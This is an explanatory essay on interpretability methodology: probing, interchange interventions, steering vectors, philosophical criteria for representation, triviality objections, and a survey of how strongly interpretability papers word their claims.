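Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by removing it. Elazar and others did this to BERT in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing. They removed the information that a probe relied on and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property is a poor guide to that property's importance.

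It is hard to remove one property without damaging others, because the same activations can carry several. Harding gives the example "The man with the children [blank] at us", where BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher might propose that BERT represents which nouns are singular and how the sentence is structured. If we remove the information about number, BERT should find the two verb forms about equally likely. But if the edit also damages the information about sentence structure, BERT may no longer connect the verb to "man" rather than "children", which could produce the same result.

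Harding therefore asks for an edit that reduces the information about one property and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. The reduction has to hold for every accurate probe that could plausibly resemble how later layers read the property, since nobody knows which probe comes closest. She suggests that these probes should be linear and as small as their accuracy allows, but treats both conditions as provisional.

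An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction than removal does. Many kinds of damage can make a network perform worse, but few would make it give exactly the answer that corresponds to another value of the property.

### What steering shows

Joshi and colleagues argue that if adding a steering vector to a language model's activations reliably makes it refuse more requests, this shows only that the vector can control refusals. Researchers may conclude that the model has an internal "refusal variable", but the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may not rely on the model's normal computation.

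For example, a vector added just before the output could make the model refuse harmless requests by raising the score of the word "Sorry", even though the model hasn't classified those requests as harmful. In the sentence-marking network, if the output copies H, setting H to 1 everywhere makes the network mark every word. This shows that H controls the marks, but it doesn't show what determines H in an ordinary run.

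Being able to decode information from a network doesn't guarantee that we can use it to control the network either. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which a probe was very accurate, but steering along its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

They would accept steering as better evidence of an internal variable if the vector worked on other kinds of input, affected little else, and combined with other interventions as a causal model predicts. Such results would help show that the variable has a role in the network's algorithm, as well as that the vector can control the network's behavior.

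### What philosophers ask of a representation

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

She offers them as building blocks that many philosophical theories share, not as a complete definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts them for research on neural networks.

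The third criterion is there to explain failures. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. This may be because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, an explanation that works only if an internal state can be wrong about the word. Carrying information may not be enough for that. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that in the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, no representation could be false.

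Some accounts omit the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation doesn't need it, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its purposes because it already requires beliefs to be accurate. Both papers still need a way to decide which property a state is about, since otherwise nobody could judge whether the state was accurate.

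Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains what a state represents in terms of the system's "task functions", which are outcomes that the system produces across a range of circumstances and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. On his account, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieves these outcomes.

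Shea's best-known example is a frog catching flies. Certain cells in its eye fire both when a little black thing passes and when flying food passes, because these are usually the same objects in the frog's surroundings. If we explain the frog's success by saying that the cells track black things, we have to add that black things tend to be food. If we say that they track food, we don't need to add this. Shea calls the second explanation "unmediated" and takes it to identify what the cells represent.

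Shea's account makes content depend on history. Egan points out in a commentary on Shea that this has well-known consequences for "swamp creatures", copies of living things that come into existence by accident. If someone typed random weights and happened to reproduce a trained network, every intervention would have the same result in both networks, but on a historical account only the trained network's states would have content, at least at first.

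Harding notes that a language model's training usually has several stages with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt also counts as a stabilising process. She avoids these questions by specifying the task herself.

### Do interchange interventions meet these demands?

A successful swap is good evidence that H carries information about the property being tested. If replacing H with its value from another input changes the output according to whether the source word starts a sentence, H must differ between words that start a sentence and words that don't. The swap is also evidence that the network uses this information, provided that it doesn't work through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

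They easily meet the third criterion as well. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues use their four-bit circuit to compare two shapes and two faces. The circuit outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does, and its variable B2 is 1 if the faces have the same expression. If both faces are smiling and we set B2 to 0, both B2 and the circuit's output are wrong. Almost any swap that should change an answer creates an error like this.

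But an artificial error doesn't tell us whether misrepresentation caused any of the network's own mistakes. To test this for the sentence about waltzes, we could replace the activations for "waltzes" in the run that went wrong with those from a sentence where it is clearly a noun, such as "The band played waltzes all night". If BERT then accepts the sentence, that supports misrepresentation as the cause of the mistake. BERT should still reject the sentence if we instead insert activations from "She waltzes beautifully", where the word is a verb.

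A mistake that a network makes without any intervention can also be described in two ways. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. We can say that its state for "same" is wrong about this pair, or that the state represents "the same, or this particular pair" and is therefore never wrong. The second description fits the results of interventions on the network better because it includes the exception.

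Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate causal model. They give two possible reasons to prefer one: the simpler model may predict more, or the larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it. A score from interchange interventions doesn't by itself show that either reason applies.

### Two properties that always agree

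Suppose that the output of the sentence-marking network copies H, and that the test texts contain no names and start every sentence with a capital letter. "Starts a sentence" and "is capitalised" then apply to exactly the same words. As labels for H, they will therefore get the same score on every swap.

More swaps won't distinguish the two hypotheses, as with the network whose two input bits were always equal. In both hypotheses the output copies H, so their predictions about everything after H are the same. They differ only in how the text determines H, so only texts in which the properties differ can distinguish them.

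Here are two such words, with the value H should have if it tracks each property. The last two columns show other candidate properties that also fit every word in the original test.

| New word | Starts a sentence | Is capitalised | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" in "I met Anna." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "we" in "it rained. we left." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Testing "Anna" alone would leave two candidates, whatever the result, but testing "we" as well distinguishes all four. If H is 1 for "Anna" and 0 for "we", it tracks capital letters, at least in these cases. Swaps that use the new words as sources confirm that the output follows H. For example, copying H from "Anna" into a word in the middle of a sentence makes the network mark that word.

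Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for more abstract labels. If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, a feature that fits the label "honesty" will fit "formality" equally well. They recommend reporting the set of examples along with the label, and testing the label on sets in which the two concepts vary independently.

Some ambiguity remains after these tests. H may respond to capital letters in general, or only to the letters A to Z, which we could check with a name such as "Élodie". Other pairs of labels differ only in wording, such as "is capitalised" and "begins with an upper-case letter", so no input can distinguish them. Shea accepts that his account leaves some indeterminacy. In one of his examples, a simple robot's internal state could represent the distance to a power source or the distance to something worth reaching.

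What H represents can also be ambiguous in a less obvious way. Suppose H tracks capital letters, and we run the network on 1,000 words of ordinary prose. Of these, 60 start a sentence, 40 are names in the middle of one, and the other 900 are in lower case. The network marks all 100 capitalised words as sentence starts, so it is wrong about the 40 names. We could say that H correctly represents those names as capitalised, or that it wrongly represents them as sentence starts.

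If we draw source words evenly from this text, interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent for "is capitalised" and 96 per cent for "starts a sentence". The higher accuracy supports "is capitalised", but Shea's account seems to support "starts a sentence". Tracking capitals helps the network only because capitals usually mark the start of a sentence, just as tracking black things helps the frog only because they are usually food.

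Shea also suggests a practical check: asking which correlation would most improve the system's performance if strengthened and most harm it if weakened. A stronger correlation between H and sentence starts would raise the network's accuracy from 96 per cent towards 100. H's correlation with capitals is already perfect, so it cannot be strengthened. The check again suggests that H represents sentence starts, although Shea regards it as fallible evidence.

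The interchange score therefore measures what H responds to and what it causes, while the content that Shea's account assigns to H also depends on what training selected the network to do. If a larger network had one activation that tracked capitals, another that tracked full stops, and a third that combined them, Shea's account would be more likely to give the first the content "capital letter". This is because giving each activation a separate job would better explain how the network finds sentence starts.

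### Can we read computation into anything?

Claims about roles face an older objection. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost any object runs almost any program, if running a program requires only that the object's states correspond to the program's states in the right order.

For example, suppose a program alternates between states A and B, and a rock warms from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we label 10 and 12 degrees "A" and 11 and 13 degrees "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. The match comes entirely from our labels, and we could choose different ones to match the rock to a different program.

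David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that an implementation must also have the program's causal structure. The rock would have to follow the program from other starting states too, not just happen to pass through the right sequence. Chalmers further required the system to have a separate part for each component of the program's state, with matching causal relations between the parts. The rock has no parts that interact in this way.

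Causal abstraction makes this reply precise by requiring matching results under interventions. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that even this requirement rules out very little if the alignment can be any invertible map. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the original ones.

They illustrate the difficulty with two circuits. The first is the one for shapes and faces, where B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and the output C is 1 if B1 = B2. The second circuit works out the answer in one step:

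- D1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
- D2 = 1 if an even number of the four inputs are 1, otherwise 0
- C = D2

In the second circuit, D1 has no effect on the output. We can still recover both variables of the first circuit from D1 and D2, since B1 always equals D1, and B2 is 1 exactly when D1 = D2. We can also imitate interventions on the first circuit. For example, to imitate setting B1 to 1, we set D1 to 1 and replace the function for D2 with one that checks only whether A3 = A4. The output then depends on A3 and A4 exactly as it would in the first circuit.

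The example also shows why matching internal values is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer and its outputs match the network's outputs. In the second circuit, D1 matches B1 on every ordinary run but has no effect. We need interventions to discover this, and we need a rule about which interventions count.

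Geiger and colleagues respond by accepting the generous definition. If we can redescribe a system's variables so that an algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, the system implements that algorithm relative to the maps we allow. They argue that this fully satisfies an interventionist, because we know how to control the system in the algorithm's terms, one variable at a time. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. For example, learning that the second circuit "implements" the first would give little insight into how the second works.

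On this view, a good explanation should generalise, because researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, may train it further, and usually care about a task with no fixed list of inputs. Suppose we explain a child's ability to compare pairs of shapes and faces by saying that the child uses the first circuit's algorithm. If the child can also tell up arrows from down arrows, we would expect the child to manage the same task with arrows in place of faces. If the child can't, the internal state represents "same expression" at most, not sameness in general.

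Geiger and colleagues report some evidence that this works for language models. In a 2025 study by Huang and others, variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on changed versions of a task. For example, the task might be to judge whether a price lies between two limits, with the currency changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

This defence answers the triviality argument, but with unrestricted maps, the claim that a network implements an algorithm adds almost nothing to the fact that it gives the right answers. The claim becomes informative when researchers limit the maps in advance and then use the algorithm to predict something new. Even then, new inputs can't distinguish between two properties that also agree on those inputs.

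### Multiple realisability

Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if different physical arrangements can produce it. Pain is the usual example, since an octopus and a human might both feel it despite their very different nervous systems. Algorithms are multiply realisable too. Geiger and colleagues mention stochastic gradient descent, a training method that programmers can implement in many ways.

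One objection to intervention experiments is that finding one arrangement that carries a property doesn't show that the network has no others. Suppose a version of the sentence-marking network uses H for edited prose and another activation, K, for messages typed in lower case, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Swapping H on edited prose succeeds every time. But a monitor that reads only H will miss every sentence start in the messages, and setting H to 0 won't stop the network from marking them.

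Causal abstraction can describe this network if we align the variable "starts a sentence" with H and K together, and give it the value 1 if either activation is 1. This requires finding K first. The objection leaves the positive result about H intact, but it undermines claims that H is the only place where the network represents sentence starts, or that the network stops representing them when H is 0. The objection matters in practice because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for a disabled one.

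The objection is also in tension with the reply to Putnam and Searle. We want maps that can group very different activations under one value, to allow for many realisations, but we also want to restrict such maps to avoid triviality. H and K seem a reasonable group because both activations have the same effect on the output and each works on a recognisable kind of text. A long list of unrelated activations, chosen because they make the hypothesis succeed, would have neither feature.

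### How strongly do papers word their claims?

Joshi and colleagues surveyed 186 claims from 50 papers and rated both the method behind each claim and its wording on Pearl's scale of association, intervention and counterfactuals. They recorded a gap when the wording ranked higher than the method. For example, a paper might train a probe, which shows an association, and write that the model "encodes" a property. The survey's coding guide places "encodes" at the highest level, counterfactuals.

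One of the 186 claims had no empirical method to rank. Of the other 185, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one level and 23 had a gap of two, so 53.5 per cent had a gap (interval roughly 44 to 63 per cent). The share was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

The figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. When the researchers discounted 12 claims that had a gap only because of a conventional verb or the word "the", as in "the circuit", the share fell to 47 per cent. They also ignored hedges when coding, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". And their coding guide conflicts with their checklist for other authors, which lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. By that standard, a probing paper could use the phrase without any gap.

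The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of annotations under human oversight, and people checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. Seven language models then classified all the claims independently. Their agreement was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.6 beforehand. All seven models agreed about the wording of only 34 per cent of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9 per cent when given a fixed prompt.

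The survey is therefore fair evidence that readers can easily take these claims to mean more than the experiments showed, but weak evidence about what the claims were intended to mean. Joshi and colleagues also warn against using it to judge whether the findings are true. "Encodes" could refer to decodability, use, role or content, and specifying which one would leave less room for misreading.

### Which counterfactuals can researchers check?

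Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims about language models are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is too pessimistic for claims about activations, because rerunning the same input with the edited activation gives the exact answer. They give the example of a claim that a model's output on a particular prompt would have been different if a set of components had been set to zero. A single run settles that claim, but not whether the components are necessary in general, which also depends on other prompts and replacement values.

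Claims about concepts are harder to test. The network marks "Anna" in "I met Anna" as the start of a sentence, and one rerun shows that it would not have done so if H had been 0. A different question is what the network would have done if it had not taken "Anna" to start a sentence. If H represents sentence starts, the same rerun answers this question too. If H represents capital letters, the question is about some other state, which the network may not have.

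There can be several reasonable ways to make the same change to a language model's representations. Suppose we ask a model which language people speak around the Eiffel Tower, and we want to know what it would have answered if it had represented the tower as being in Rome. We could replace only the subspace that seems to carry the city, or replace all the activations for the landmark with those for the Colosseum. The first edit might leave the answer as "French" while the second changes it to "Italian". Each run gives the exact effect of the edit we made, but neither shows which edit matches the change we intended.

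The demand for controlled supervision makes sense here. Researchers can write pairs of texts that differ in one concept and as little else as possible, then compare the effect of rewriting the text with the effect of editing the activations. One text in each pair could state that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, for example. If an edit chosen using some pairs reproduces the effect of rewriting the text in other pairs, that is evidence that the edit changes the intended concept. The evidence is weaker if the rewritten texts also change the country, the language or the tone, because the test would then support an edit that changes them too.
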